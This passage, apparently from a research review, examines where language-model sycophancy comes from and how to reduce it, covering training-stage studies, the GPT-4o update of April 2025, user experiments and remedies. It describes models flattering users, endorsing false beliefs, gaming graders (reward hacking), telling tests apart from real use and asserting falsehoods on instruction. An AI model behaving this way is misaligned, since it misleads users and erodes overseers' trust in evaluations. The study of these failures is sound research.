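If a few bad training pairs caused the sycophancy, removing them should reduce it. Blank and colleagues measured how the model's activations on the sycophancy test changed between the SFT and DPO checkpoints. They then removed the training pairs for which the difference in activations between the chosen and rejected answers was closest in direction to that change. Removing 60,000 pairs had little effect, although in earlier work by other researchers, removing 30,000 this way had eliminated 63% of a different unwanted behaviour. Fel and colleagues removed 30,000 pairs using a different direction and got a small but statistically significant reduction in sycophancy.

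The opposite approach also failed. Blank and colleagues used a second method to select the 25,000 delta-learning pairs that should have taught the most sycophancy, and trained student models on them. These students were more sycophantic than students trained on 25,000 random pairs, but by less than three percentage points.

Training on random subsets of the delta-learning data helps explain both failures. The student gave in 14% of the time with 10,000 random pairs and 27% with 50,000, and it matched the official DPO checkpoint with 75,000. Removing over 70% of the full dataset at random could therefore leave the same sycophancy. It seems to come from a weak signal spread across many ordinary answers.

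Nobody has fully explained how the student learns to handle users' objections from this data. The log-ratio argument covers only prompts like those in the data, which contain almost no objections, so the student must learn to handle them from other differences between the teachers. Fel and colleagues treat this as a case of subliminal learning, in which a model picks up another model's trait from text that doesn't display it.

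### The objection that the model learned a taste for agreement

Even without any examples of a model backing down, the data might still have taught the broader lesson that "agreement is good", as Shapira and colleagues put it. Blank and colleagues tested this by having a language model score how strongly each chosen and rejected answer endorsed the user's stated or implied view, on a scale from 0 to 1. They didn't tell the model which answer was which. Chosen answers averaged 0.50 and rejected ones averaged 0.51.

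The prompts in which the user was wrong are more informative. In 3,761 pairs, exactly one of the two answers endorsed the user's false belief, and that answer was chosen only 10.6% of the time. When the belief was true, the endorsing answer was chosen 87.3% of the time. In both cases, the labels usually favored the correct answer. If the false-belief pairs are representative, the mixed-pair bias statistic B would be clearly negative, and the covariance formula would predict less agreement with false beliefs.

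This is a good answer to the objection as Shapira and colleagues state it, but the judge was told to ignore politeness, praise and warmth, so it would have missed a preference for a deferential manner. Chosen answers scored higher along Yang and colleagues' agreement direction, but that doesn't settle the matter. The measure may partly reflect a cheerful tone, since the datasets that scored highest on it were full of words such as "pleased", "glad" and "fun".

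A rise in sycophancy during preference training doesn't prove that evaluators rewarded it, even when evaluators elsewhere have shown such a bias. In the delta-learning result, no evaluator chose between the answers, and the labels only record which model wrote each one. Even a preference for a deferential tone wouldn't mean the student had learned to please evaluators. A shortage of labels doesn't explain the result either, since more comparisons made the student more sycophantic.

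Evaluators may still be indirectly responsible. Qwen3-32B may have learned its own tendency to give in from preference training. Yang and colleagues raise the same problem for SFT, because much of the SFT data they studied came from models that had already undergone preference training. Sycophancy that appears during one model's SFT could therefore be copied from another model, which learned it because evaluators rewarded it.

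### Where the stage studies disagree

Yang and colleagues tested the same OLMo 3 checkpoints and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Across three benchmarks and three open lineages, the SFT checkpoint always had at least 92% of the sycophancy score that the model had after preference training. On their benchmark of factual objections, DPO raised OLMo 3's score from 60.5% to 63.8%, a rise of 3.3 points, compared with the 19 points that Blank and colleagues found.

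The wording of the objections can explain most of this gap. Yang and colleagues began with a simple counter-claim, such as "I think it's...", and escalated to arguments and citations. Blank and colleagues also tried objections that named a wrong answer, but left these out of their main results. The table shows how often each checkpoint gave in.

| Checkpoint | Objection names no answer | Objection names a wrong answer |
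|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 after SFT | 12.5% | 97.5% |
| OLMo 3 after DPO | 31.6% | 96.7% |
| Tülu 3 after SFT | 11.4% | 71.4% |
| Tülu 3 after DPO | 7.0% | 61.2% |

OLMo 3 already gave in to nearly all of the stronger objections after SFT, so a test that used only those would have found no increase at DPO. For Tülu 3, Yang and colleagues also saw sycophancy drop at the DPO stage, from 50.9% to 45.1%, and Yao and colleagues found a drop there too. Since three different tests found a drop, it is fairly safe to say that preference training can reduce sycophancy and that its effect depends on the training recipe.

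Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks can also make a model agree with users more. On a benchmark of opinions about politics, philosophy and language research, DPO raised OLMo 3's agreement with the user by 2.2 points, and the final stage, which used this kind of reinforcement learning, raised it by another 11.7. Yang and colleagues don't explain why rewarding correct answers would have this effect.

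Studies of how models respond to claims in the prompt are harder to reconcile. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (Gupta, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared pretrained and released versions of five models using seven kinds of misleading cue, including a suggested answer and a fake earlier reply by the assistant. Llama 3.1 changed its answer on 11 questions before post-training and about 5,950 after it. Three other families showed a similar jump, but pretrained Qwen2.5 changed its answer more often than its released version. The researchers conclude that post-training largely creates the susceptibility to such cues.

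Yao and colleagues try to reconcile this with their findings by distinguishing flips from push. That distinction can't fully explain the discrepancy, because in their own tests the firmer released models flipped less often than the pretrained ones. A more likely reason is that Gupta and colleagues report numbers of flips instead of rates. A flip requires a correct answer to the plain question, so a pretrained model that rarely gave the correct letter would show few flips however suggestible it was.

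*Not Just RLHF* (2026) avoids that problem by testing both versions of each model on the same questions, using only those that both had answered correctly with over 80% probability. In 10 of 12 comparisons, pretrained models abandoned the correct answer under pressure at least as often as released ones. When the pressure came in the assistant's role, Qwen's rate fell from 92% before post-training to 38% after.

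One apparent conflict may come from a misreading. Yao and colleagues cite *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues, 2026) as evidence that small pretrained models abandon about half of their correct answers when the user expresses doubt. But "Base" in that paper's results means a run without any intervention on the model's activations. One sample reply begins "You are absolutely correct to question me!", which sounds much more like a finished chat assistant than a pretrained model.

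In the largest of these studies, *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, Huang and Cai (2026) followed 741 checkpoints from 30 lineages and found that most models already gave in to pressure before post-training. This conflicts with what Yao and colleagues found about objections in conversation, but the two studies used different methods. Huang and Cai wrote the model's first answer themselves, a verdict on whether some action was wrong or acceptable, so that every checkpoint started from the same position. Yao and colleagues counted only correct answers that the model had reached by itself. A pretrained model may well hold on to its own answer more firmly than to one written for it.

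Huang and Cai also included a neutral follow-up, in which the user says only that they have been looking at the question again. At the end of its first pretraining stage, OLMo 3 abandoned the planted verdict 46% of the time after that remark alone. To avoid counting this instability as sycophancy, they measured only the additional flips caused by pressure. When the pressure was a stated opinion, the additional flips rose from 24 to 59 percentage points within 2,000 training steps, at the point where the developers began to mix instructions and answers into the pretraining data. Apertus, a Swiss model, showed its clearest rise at supervised fine-tuning, and K2-Horizon already flipped under pressure at the earliest checkpoint available.

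The OLMo 3 result suggests that studies may also disagree over stages because they use "base model" to mean quite different things. A "pretrained" model may already have seen thousands of example conversations. Gupta and colleagues make a similar point about Qwen2.5, whose developers used earlier chat models to filter its pretraining data and write some of it.

### The same average on different questions

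An average rate also doesn't show whether a model has changed which questions it gives in on. In one of Huang and Cai's scenarios, someone puts peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly allergy. When the user disputed the planted verdict, the probability of a flip rose from 12% to 94% in Hermes 3, but only from 49% to 60% in Meta's own chat model, which comes from the same pretrained version of Llama 3.1.

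To see where such patterns come from, Huang and Cai predicted how much each question would sway a released model. They first based the prediction on an earlier checkpoint's behaviour without pressure, then measured how much adding that checkpoint's reaction to pressure improved it. For Tülu 3 with eight billion parameters, adding the DPO checkpoint's reaction removed 85% of the error left by the first prediction. Using the reaction of a model trained differently from the same pretrained version removed only 19%. Pretrained checkpoints' reactions usually improved the prediction very little. Post-training therefore largely determines which questions elicit sycophancy, even where it leaves the overall amount unchanged.

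### Small models and single letters

Most of this evidence comes from models with three to eight billion parameters, because few larger ones have public checkpoints for every stage. Yao and colleagues tested how claims in the prompt affect models of up to 72 billion parameters and found that the effect was no smaller in larger models. Post-training also increased firmness at every size. Fel and colleagues ran DPO on OLMo models with 13 and 32 billion parameters, and a penalty on sycophancy reduced sycophancy in those models too, which suggests that the effect of DPO isn't limited to the smallest model.

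The tests are also narrow. Yao and colleagues measured the probability of a single letter, and Blank and colleagues allowed only ten tokens for the second reply. Yang and colleagues did include open-ended requests for advice, where the tendency to validate the user's feelings jumped at SFT in all three lineages. None of this shows what happens when a model reasons at length before it replies. Huang and Cai included a version of OLMo 3 trained to reason this way, but they examined its replies after an empty thinking block.

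## Evidence from deployed assistants

The stage studies used small open models, mostly on questions with known answers. Commercial assistants are larger and have hundreds of millions of users, but their developers rarely disclose how a particular round of preference training went. The main exception is an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. OpenAI withdrew the update within days because it had made the model sycophantic.

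### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday the problem was clear, and that night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

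OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The GPT‑4o update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, along with memory changes and fresher data, among other things. OpenAI's early assessment was that these changes together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It thought the button data had probably amplified the shift, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence of a broad effect. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter OpenAI account from earlier the same week, gave only one cause, too much focus on short-term feedback.

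Before the release, offline tests on fixed sets of prompts had generally looked good. In an A/B test, which gives different versions of a product to different users, the small group with the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. None of the release tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the model because of the positive test results, despite the testers' impressions, and later said this was the wrong decision. It promised to let behavioural problems block a release even when A/B results look good, to add sycophancy tests to its release checks, to give hands-on testing more weight and to base training more on long-term satisfaction.

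OpenAI's published rules for its models discourage sycophancy, so the update lowered quality by the company's own standard, even though early users approved of it. The A/B test was poorly suited to detecting this because its metrics included thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, the same kind of data that the new reward signal used. A good result therefore partly confirmed that the model had learned what it was rewarded for.

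The episode doesn't show which change was responsible. OpenAI had found each one beneficial by itself, but small effects can add up to a reversal. Suppose the main reward scores corrections 0.2 higher than agreeing answers, and two changes each add 0.15 to the score of agreeing answers. Corrections still lead by 0.05 with either change alone, but agreeing answers lead by 0.1 with both, so training starts to favor agreement. We also don't know whether the button data reflected a real preference for flattery or the reward model exaggerated a weak one, because OpenAI published neither reward scores nor rates of sycophancy before and after the update.

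### What users prefer

Experiments can test more directly whether people like agreeable answers. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in a dispute in which Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong. They read a reply that either affirmed their actions or agreed with the Reddit verdict. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot for eight turns. Cheng and colleagues (2025) had reported the first and third experiments in a preprint.

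The table gives the estimated effect of an affirming reply compared with a disapproving one, on seven-point scales.

| Experiment | Rated quality | Wish to use it again | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, varying tone (804 people) | +0.64 | +0.83 | +2.07 | −1.34 |
| Imagined dispute, varying the stated author (801 people) | +0.90 | +0.96 | +1.55 | −1.04 |
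| Live chat about a real conflict (800 people) | +0.46 | +0.61 | +1.03 | −0.49 |

Making the reply sound warm or machine-like did not significantly change any of these four results, which suggests that participants were responding to its content. But every reply either affirmed or disapproved, so participants may have disliked criticism more than they liked agreement.

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 500 people talk to sycophantic, neutral and challenging versions of a chatbot, unlabelled and in random order, and then choose one to continue with. The sycophantic version was chosen by 54.6% of them, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while those who chose the challenging version more often said that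 it gave the most objective advice.

Ibrahim and colleagues also ran a three-week trial with 1,364 people. Throughout the trial, people who used the sycophantic chatbot rated their conversations as more helpful than people who used the neutral one did, but they ended up less satisfied with their real-world social interactions (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7). OpenAI plans to rely more on long-term satisfaction, but if users still approve of a flattering assistant after three weeks, collecting their ratings later may not remove the bias.

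More flattery doesn't always win more approval. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) had 200 people discuss policy questions with versions of GPT-5.4-mini instructed to be objective, mildly sycophantic or strongly sycophantic, or with a version given no such instructions. The objective version got the lowest ratings for respect and satisfaction, but the two sycophantic versions were rated no higher than the version without them. Naveed and Fain couldn't tell whether people disliked the objective version's disagreement or the way it expressed it.

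In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) found that people rated a chatbot instructed to be more sycophantic as less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. The 1,500 participants each made ten decisions, such as how to invest money or how much to give away. They were also somewhat less willing to use the more sycophantic chatbot again, though the evidence for this was weaker.

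Together, these results suggest that approval rises with agreement up to about the level of current assistants, then levels off or falls. Users' tastes could therefore explain why assistants became agreeable, but would explain less well why training would make them extremely agreeable. A reward model might still have that effect if it had learned the broad link between agreement and reward that Bhattacharjee and colleagues describe, because it would then score flattery too highly even when users wouldn't like it.

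### Effects on users' judgement

In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, affirming replies made people more certain that they were right and less willing to apologise or make amends. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had read a disapproving reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an affirming one. Telling participants that an AI had written the reply lowered their opinion of the reply but didn't reduce its influence.

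An assistant can mislead people in this way without stating anything false. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) considers an assistant that chooses examples to fit the user's hypothesis. Suppose a user suspects that a hidden rule allows only even numbers, when it allows any whole number. The assistant offers ten valid examples, all even. If the user assumes they were chosen at random, each is twice as likely under the suspected rule as under the true one. Together, the ten examples turn odds of 1 to 1 into about 1,000 to 1 in favour of the wrong rule. In the paper's experiment, people who used a GPT model without special instructions became 5.4 points more confident on average between the first round and the third.

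Someone who knows that the assistant picks examples to suit them would learn nothing from ten even numbers, so they wouldn't be misled. Conlon and Schwardmann use this idea to explain why their ordinary chatbot brought people's views closer together, even though it gave 63% more arguments for the side the user already leaned towards than against it. People who leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than they did without a chatbot. Of 249 researchers asked to predict the outcome, 82% had expected the chatbot to drive people further apart. It also improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations on tasks with a correct answer. The more sycophantic chatbot reduced the convergence but didn't push people further apart than having no chatbot.

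These findings are compatible with those of Cheng and colleagues, whose experiments had no group that received no advice. The experiments show that affirmation leads to worse judgement than criticism does, but not whether an affirming assistant is better or worse than none. The tasks also differ. A chatbot can add facts to an investment decision, but in a personal quarrel it has only one side's account.

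### Whether assistants have become less sycophantic

OpenAI and Anthropic both report large reductions in sycophancy on their own measures. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes scoring responses for sycophancy and using that score as a reward in training. OpenAI then tested the model on fixed prompts and on a random sample of replies to real users.

Anthropic's most detailed figures come from *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026). The company identified 37,657 conversations in which people sought personal guidance, out of a million from March and April 2026. It used an automatic classifier to assess whether Claude was willing to push back, kept its position when challenged, praised ideas in proportion to their merit and spoke frankly. Anthropic reports sycophantic behaviour in 9% of conversations overall, 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality,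 in a passage quoted by Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI.

Anthropic later trained newer models on relationship guidance. It tested them by having each one write the next reply in real conversations where earlier versions of Claude had been sycophantic.

| Newer model | Older model | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, fast version | GPT-4o | Fixed prompts | Score fell from 0.145 to 0.052 |
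| GPT-5, reasoning version | GPT-4o | Fixed prompts | Score fell from 0.145 to 0.040 |
| GPT-5, fast version | GPT-4o | Random sample of replies to real users | Prevalence fell by 69% (free users) and 75% (paying users) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Continuing conversations that had already become sycophantic | Half the rate on relationships |

The last test is deliberately hard, so its result doesn't mean that the 9% rate in ordinary conversations has also halved. The two companies' scores aren't comparable either, because each company uses its own definition and grader. A model trained to lower its sycophancy score may also learn to get better scores from the grader without becoming less sycophantic. This makes OpenAI's result on fixed prompts less convincing if the same grader supplied both the reward and the test score.

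A lower sycophancy score can come with other problems. In its 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports markedly less sycophancy than in Sonnet 4.6, but slightly more "wet blanket" responses, which are overly discouraging, dismissive or moralising. It also found that the model's internal activations largely distinguished tests from real use. The effect on behaviour has been modest so far, but it is a reason to sample real conversations as well.

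Newer models haven't improved on every related measure. Anthropic relies heavily on an automated audit. *Automated Behavioral Audit* describes how one model conducts about 2,300 simulated investigations of the model under test and another scores its behaviour. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 is less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. It more often obeys system prompts telling it to assert a falsehood it judges fairly harmless. This differs from endorsing a user's mistaken belief, so a test of sycophancy alone would miss it.

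Outside researchers have found less clear progress. Conlon and Schwardmann sent 60 standard opening messages to 102 models from 17 companies and found no upward trend in sycophancy. Naveed and Fain found that the ordinary GPT-5.4-mini still agreed with the user's stated view on 72% to 80% of questions in three sets, where 50% would be neutral. When a simulated user repeatedly argued for wrong answers, its final accuracy was 60%, compared with 82% for the objective version. The two versions were almost equally accurate without pressure, so the ordinary model could correctly answer many of the questions it got wrong under pressure.

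### What field data leave out

Records from a deployed assistant contain plenty of evidence about whether users approved of its answers, but little about whether the answers were good. Nobody checks most answers, and many have no agreed standard to be checked against. Cheng and colleagues used the Reddit community's verdict as a substitute and found that 11 leading models of the time affirmed the user in 51% of cases where the community had not. That verdict may reflect the norms of one group. Anthropic's classifier has a different limitation, because standing firm when challenged is good only if the original position was right.

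The records also can't show how a model would have behaved with different labels, because the versions of GPT-4o before and after the update differed in several ways besides their reward signals. Later reductions in sycophancy don't reveal its cause either, since a penalty can suppress a behaviour regardless of what caused it. Outsiders don't have the reward scores, so they can't tell whether the reward model matched users' approval.

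### Releases and logs that would identify the cause

A developer could learn much more by releasing combinations of changes. Three changes, such as a new reward signal, a memory feature and fresher data, make eight possible versions. OpenAI often tests adjustments separately and then combines them, which would cover five of the eight: the old model, three versions with one change each, and the full update. Each of the other three leaves one change out of the full update. If the developer trained those from the same checkpoint and randomly assigned users to all eight, it could measure the effect of each change and any effect that appears only in combination.

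If 9% of conversations were sycophantic under the old model, grading about 1,600 conversations per version would be enough for an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 12%. It is harder to find a measure of sycophancy that doesn't depend on user approval.

To find what caused the change, the developer would also need to log the score each reward signal gave to every sampled answer, including answers users never saw. The developer could use those scores to calculate the reward tilt of each signal separately. Comparing the scores with random users' choices between agreeing answers and corrections, as in an audit, would show whether the tilt came from users or from the reward model. To measure how much of the sycophancy came from the original labels, the developer could train another model from the same checkpoint on the same number of labels from people who had time to check the answers.

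## Remedies and which cause each one addresses

Retraining on labels from people who had time to check the answers could improve the model and would also test why its answers got worse. If the original evaluators' tastes were the cause, the new labels should fix the problem. If there were too few labels, the same number from better judges should help less. Most remedies can help identify the cause in this way, although some should work under either explanation.

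| Remedy | If evaluators' tastes cause the loss | If scarce data or misfitted rewards cause it |
|---|---|---|
| More labels from the same evaluators | No improvement, and the bias becomes more certain | Quality improves |
| As many labels from better-informed evaluators | Quality improves | Little change, unless the new labels are also less noisy |
| A penalty on agreement | Less agreement with false beliefs | Less agreement, but other errors remain |
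| Stopping earlier | Helps only if quality rose first | Helps only if quality rose first |
| Averaging several reward models | Little change | Quality improves if the models make different errors |
| Sound expert labels on the answers that optimisation favours | Quality improves | Quality improves |

### Penalising agreement

When evaluators favour agreement and developers can't replace them, Shapira and colleagues suggest subtracting a penalty λ from the reward of every answer that endorses a user's false belief. The size of λ depends on the exponential moments m₁ and m₀, the averages of e^(βr) over the base policy's agreeing answers and its corrections, respectively.

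The penalty multiplies the weight of every agreeing answer by e^(−βλ), so agreement stays at the base policy's rate if m₁ · e^(−βλ) = m₀. Solving for λ, and ruling out negative penalties, gives

λ* = max{0, (1/β) · log(m₁/m₀)}.

In the earlier example, 30% of base answers agreed with the user, and each scored 0.5 higher than a correction. Training at β = 2 raised agreement to 54%. With m₁ = 2.72 and m₀ = 1, λ* = ½ · log 2.72 = 0.5. A penalty of 0.5 exactly cancels the difference in score, so agreement returns to 30%.

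Of all policies that agree no more often than the base policy, the penalised policy has the smallest KL divergence from the policy trained without a penalty. It changes only the total probability of agreeing answers and the total probability of corrections. Within each group, answers keep the relative probabilities that training gave them, and changing those too would increase the divergence.

This also means that the penalty doesn't affect which agreeing answers the model gives. In the example with uneven scores, corrections always scored 0.2, while one agreeing answer in ten scored 1 and the rest 0. At β = 5, λ* is 0.35, which holds agreement at 30%. But training raises the share of agreeing answers that score 1 from 10% to 94%. If those answers score highly because they defend the false belief persuasively, users may be worse off even though the agreement rate hasn't changed.

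Developers would also have to recalculate the penalty whenever they changed the optimisation pressure. In the same example, λ* is zero at β = 1 and 0.16 at β = 3. Best-of-N needs a different calculation because it uses only the answers' ranks. With best-of-4 in the first example, a penalty of 0.49 leaves agreement at 76%, while a penalty of 0.51 cuts it to under 1%.

### Errors in the agreement detector

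To apply the penalty, developers need to know both that an answer agrees with the user and that the user is wrong. Penalising all agreement would make correct answers less frequent when the user is right. Suppose the base policy agrees with a correct user 90% of the time, and the reward before the penalty is the same whether the answer agrees or disagrees. A penalty of 0.5 at β = 2 would lower the agreement rate to 77%.

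Agreement is also hard to detect. Shapira and colleagues point out that an answer can endorse a belief implicitly or through selective framing, and that a neutral answer can look like mild endorsement. They warn that a policy may learn to exploit a detector's systematic errors.

The danger grows with optimisation pressure. Suppose the detector in the first example misses one agreeing answer in five, regardless of the answer's reward. With the penalty of 0.5, agreement is 37% at β = 2, fairly close to the intended 30%. At β = 10, agreement is 93%, and the detector missed nearly all of the agreeing answers. A larger penalty would hardly help, because it doesn't apply to the answers the detector misses.

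In an early experiment, described in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, Papadatos and Freedman (2024) applied a linear probe to the reward model. A linear probe is a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of a model's internal activations. They lowered the reward whenever the probe detected markers of sycophancy, and optimising this corrected reward made several open models less sycophantic. Shapira and colleagues take this as support for using one penalty on all prompts where the user is wrong, but they haven't tested λ* themselves. They consider it fairly easy to reduce a behaviour by penalising it, and think the more important question is whether the other benefits of preference training survive.

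### Limiting what a reward can learn

A penalty works only on biases that someone has thought to look for. Gaebler and colleagues also tried to stop unwanted preferences from entering the reward. Their reward is a weighted sum of scores on written criteria. In one version, they ruled out negative weights on desirable behaviours and positive weights on undesirable ones, except for two criteria about political arguments. The preference data could then determine the size of these weights but couldn't reverse their signs.

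One experiment tested whether criteria-based rewards resist biased labels. It changed a growing share of the preference labels in a job recommendation task to favour the gender stereotype. Policies trained with ordinary neural reward models made more stereotyped recommendations as the share grew, even for films, which were not part of the training task. Policies trained with the criteria-based reward changed little. One of its criteria measures whether a model treats people differently by gender, but none can directly reward the stereotype.

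Because the researchers added the bias themselves, this is unusually direct evidence about evaluators' preferences passing into a policy. It is weaker evidence that sign constraints help, since the criteria-based reward resisted the bias about equally well without them. A bias can also enter through a permitted criterion that correlates with it. For example, rewarding warmth might still favour some agreement.

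Even with a heavy penalty on sycophancy, some of the framing gap remained, partly because the grader sometimes gave the more sycophantic answer the lower sycophancy score. Averaging several gradings would reduce such grading errors. The models also learned only from a fixed set of answers, so they had little chance to find new ones that would fool the grader.

### Changing who labels, or how many labels they give

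Better-informed evaluators could remove a bias at its source. In the shopping experiment by Liang and colleagues, training on feedback given after the outcome led to much better purchases than training on immediate feedback. Labelling by people who didn't write the prompts might also help, but this hasn't been tested. Shapira and colleagues also suggest using feedback from AI judges that follow explicit rules, although Gemma's rankings rewarded sycophancy despite a constitution that discourages it.

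An improvement from using better-informed evaluators doesn't prove that the original evaluators were biased, because better information also reduces random mistakes. The new labels may help partly by reducing the effect of those mistakes, as a larger dataset would.

More labels from the same biased evaluators would only make the bias appear more reliably in the data. If 62% of them prefer an answer that agrees with the user to one that corrects the user, there is about a one in 20 chance that the agreeing answer won't come out ahead in 50 comparisons. With 5,000 comparisons that chance is practically zero, so training follows the wrong preference more reliably.

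### More comparisons and less pressure

If the evaluators are sound, more comparisons should help. They did so in the gold-model simulations, though each doubling of the data added little.

Developers can also reduce the optimisation pressure, for example by matching the KL divergence to the amount of data, as Aouad and colleagues recommend. This takes little effort and doesn't require a diagnosis. But if answers improve, developers learn little about the cause, because stopping near a peak in answer quality helps under either explanation.

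It is hard to know when to stop, because the learned reward often keeps rising after quality has peaked. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* proposes a signal that requires no outside judge. The policy writes answers with the grading rubric in view. The researchers then calculate how probable the policy finds those answers with and without the rubric:

gap = average log-probability per token without the rubric − average log-probability per token with it.

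The gap is normally negative, and it approaches zero as the policy learns to answer without the rubric the way it would with it. When the gap stops closing, the policy has probably stopped improving. In four training runs, the gap peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the score from the panel of three stronger judges, while the training judge's score peaked at or near the last checkpoint every time. However, the gap measures how fully a policy has absorbed its rubric, so it can't be used to tell whether the rubric is wrong.

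### Averaging several reward models

An ensemble scores each answer with several reward models and combines the scores. If the models' errors are independent, averaging five models divides the variance of the error by five. Suppose answer quality and each model's error are normally distributed with variance 1. The highest-scoring of 1,000 answers is then, on average, 2.3 standard deviations better than the average answer with one reward model and 3.0 better with five. With a perfect reward model, it would be 3.2 better.

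Reward models fitted to the same labels rarely make fully independent errors. If all five models share half of the error variance, the gain is only 2.6. Averaging does not remove a preference that the evaluators share, because every model has it. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) cites earlier work in which ensembles reduced reward hacking but did not eliminate it, as one would expect when models share errors.

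### Labels where optimisation leads

The choice of which answers to label can matter more than the number of labels. Random samples from the base policy rarely include the answers that a judge badly overrates, but optimisation makes those answers more common.

Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, studied how to spend a small budget of expert labels before training. Developers start with a cheap judge, have experts label a few answers, use those labels to correct the judge, and then train the policy on the corrected reward r. Experts' labels give the true quality q. If ρ is the distribution from which developers draw the answers to label, then

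shortfall ≤ (β/2) · C · Var_ρ(q − r).

The shortfall is how much worse the trained policy does than one trained on true quality, counting both quality and the KL penalty. The variance measures the error that remains on the kind of answer that was labelled. C measures coverage. The ratio for each answer is the highest probability that any plausible trained policy would give it, divided by its probability under ρ. C is the largest of these ratios, so it is huge if training might favour an answer that experts would almost never see.

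Envelope sampling chooses ρ to make C as small as possible, which it does by drawing each answer in proportion to that highest probability. In the simplest version, developers assume that correcting the judge could change one answer's lead over another by at most c. If a policy trained on the uncorrected judge gives an answer probability s, the most favourable correction multiplies its odds by e^(βc). Its highest probability is therefore

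s / (s + (1 − s) · e^(−βc)).

Before the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one, this formula raises the probability of a common answer only slightly, but it can make a rare one up to e^(βc) times as likely. Developers can sample from the resulting distribution by drawing answers from the judge-optimised policy and discarding a share of the common ones. They usually can't verify the assumption that the judge is wrong by no more than c.

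In the first experiment, a 27-billion-parameter model answered trivia questions after the user had suggested a wrong answer. It could choose only between the correct answer and the user's, and it was wrong 3.1% of the time. Dandapanthula and colleagues instructed another copy of the model to judge answers and reward agreement. Optimising for that judge at β = 4 raised the error rate to 37.7%. They then corrected the judge's score for each answer that had a true label.

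After 256 labels, the error rate was still 33.5% with answers drawn from the base policy but 2.1% with envelope samples, which was lower than before optimisation. Base samples were correct 97% of the time, so they seldom included the answers the judge overrated. Labelling every answer at least once took about 450 envelope draws but more than 14,000 base draws. The experiment was an easy test of the method, though, because with two possible answers and the settings used, envelope sampling picks each about half the time. The researchers also calculated the exponential tilt exactly instead of training a policy.

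In the second experiment, which did involve training, a four-billion-parameter model wrote clinical notes from transcripts of doctors' appointments, and an AI judge scored the notes for completeness. Some notes contained invented vital signs. The judge gave full marks to one note that listed figures for blood pressure, heart rate and three other measures, although the doctor had said only that the readings looked normal.

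For each sampling method, a stronger model, GPT-5.6 Terra, reviewed eight notes in place of physicians, and another model used its reviews to rewrite the judge's instructions. The policy was then trained with DPO. The table shows the results after 64 updates, including those for a simpler method that labels notes taken directly from the judge-optimised policy.

| Notes used to correct the judge | Quality (0 to 1) | Notes with three or more invented vital signs |
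|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.651 | 1.6% |
| From the base policy | 0.589 | 15.1% |
| From the judge-optimised policy | 0.680 | 0.5% |
| From the envelope | 0.666 | 2.1% |

After 128 updates, quality had fallen to 0.563 with base samples and was 0.658 with envelope samples. The original judge still gave the higher completeness score to the model that invented more. Envelope sampling mainly prevented a loss of quality in this experiment, since the model trained with it scored almost the same as the untrained model.

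Labelling samples from the judge-optimised policy, the simpler method, did at least as well as envelope sampling here, so most of the benefit came from labelling the answers that optimisation favours. Envelope sampling's extra weight on rare answers matters more when a judge overrates several kinds of bad answer by different amounts. In a simulation of that case, sampling from the judge-optimised policy repeatedly produced the most overrated answer and missed the others, while envelope sampling found them all. Developers already use a version of the simpler method when they collect new comparisons on the current model's answers between rounds of training.

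These expert labels can correct both evaluator bias and reward errors if the experts judge accurately. An expert's verdict gives q directly, so comparing it with the reward measures the whole gap, q − r, whether the original evaluators or the reward model caused it. The trivia judge was deliberately biased toward agreement, and the clinical judge overlooked fabricated content. If the experts shared those faults, envelope sampling would collect many labels on the answers they overrate, and those labels would confirm the error.

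### Rubrics that separate the best answers

Errors among the top-ranked answers do the most damage under strong optimisation. To reduce them, Zhang and colleagues built rubrics from answers that were already very good. GPT-4.1 first wrote a rubric for each prompt, then compared two strong answers and added or refined criteria based on what distinguished them. In the iterative version, the researchers used the updated rubric to pick the next two answers to compare.

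The comparison answers came from a good model (Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite), a great one (Gemini 2.5 Pro) or a varied group of strong models. Zhang and colleagues then trained an eight-billion-parameter policy with each kind of rubric. The table gives each policy's win rate against a stronger version of the same model, and how often the rubric's choice between two answers matched GPT-4.1's, with ties counted as errors.

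| Rubric refined with | Win rate, health | Win rate, finance | Agreement on stronger answers | Agreement on weaker answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No answers | 21.7% | 37.2% | 40.3% | 66.2% |
| One good pair | 22.4% | 39.1% | 42.2% | 67.9% |
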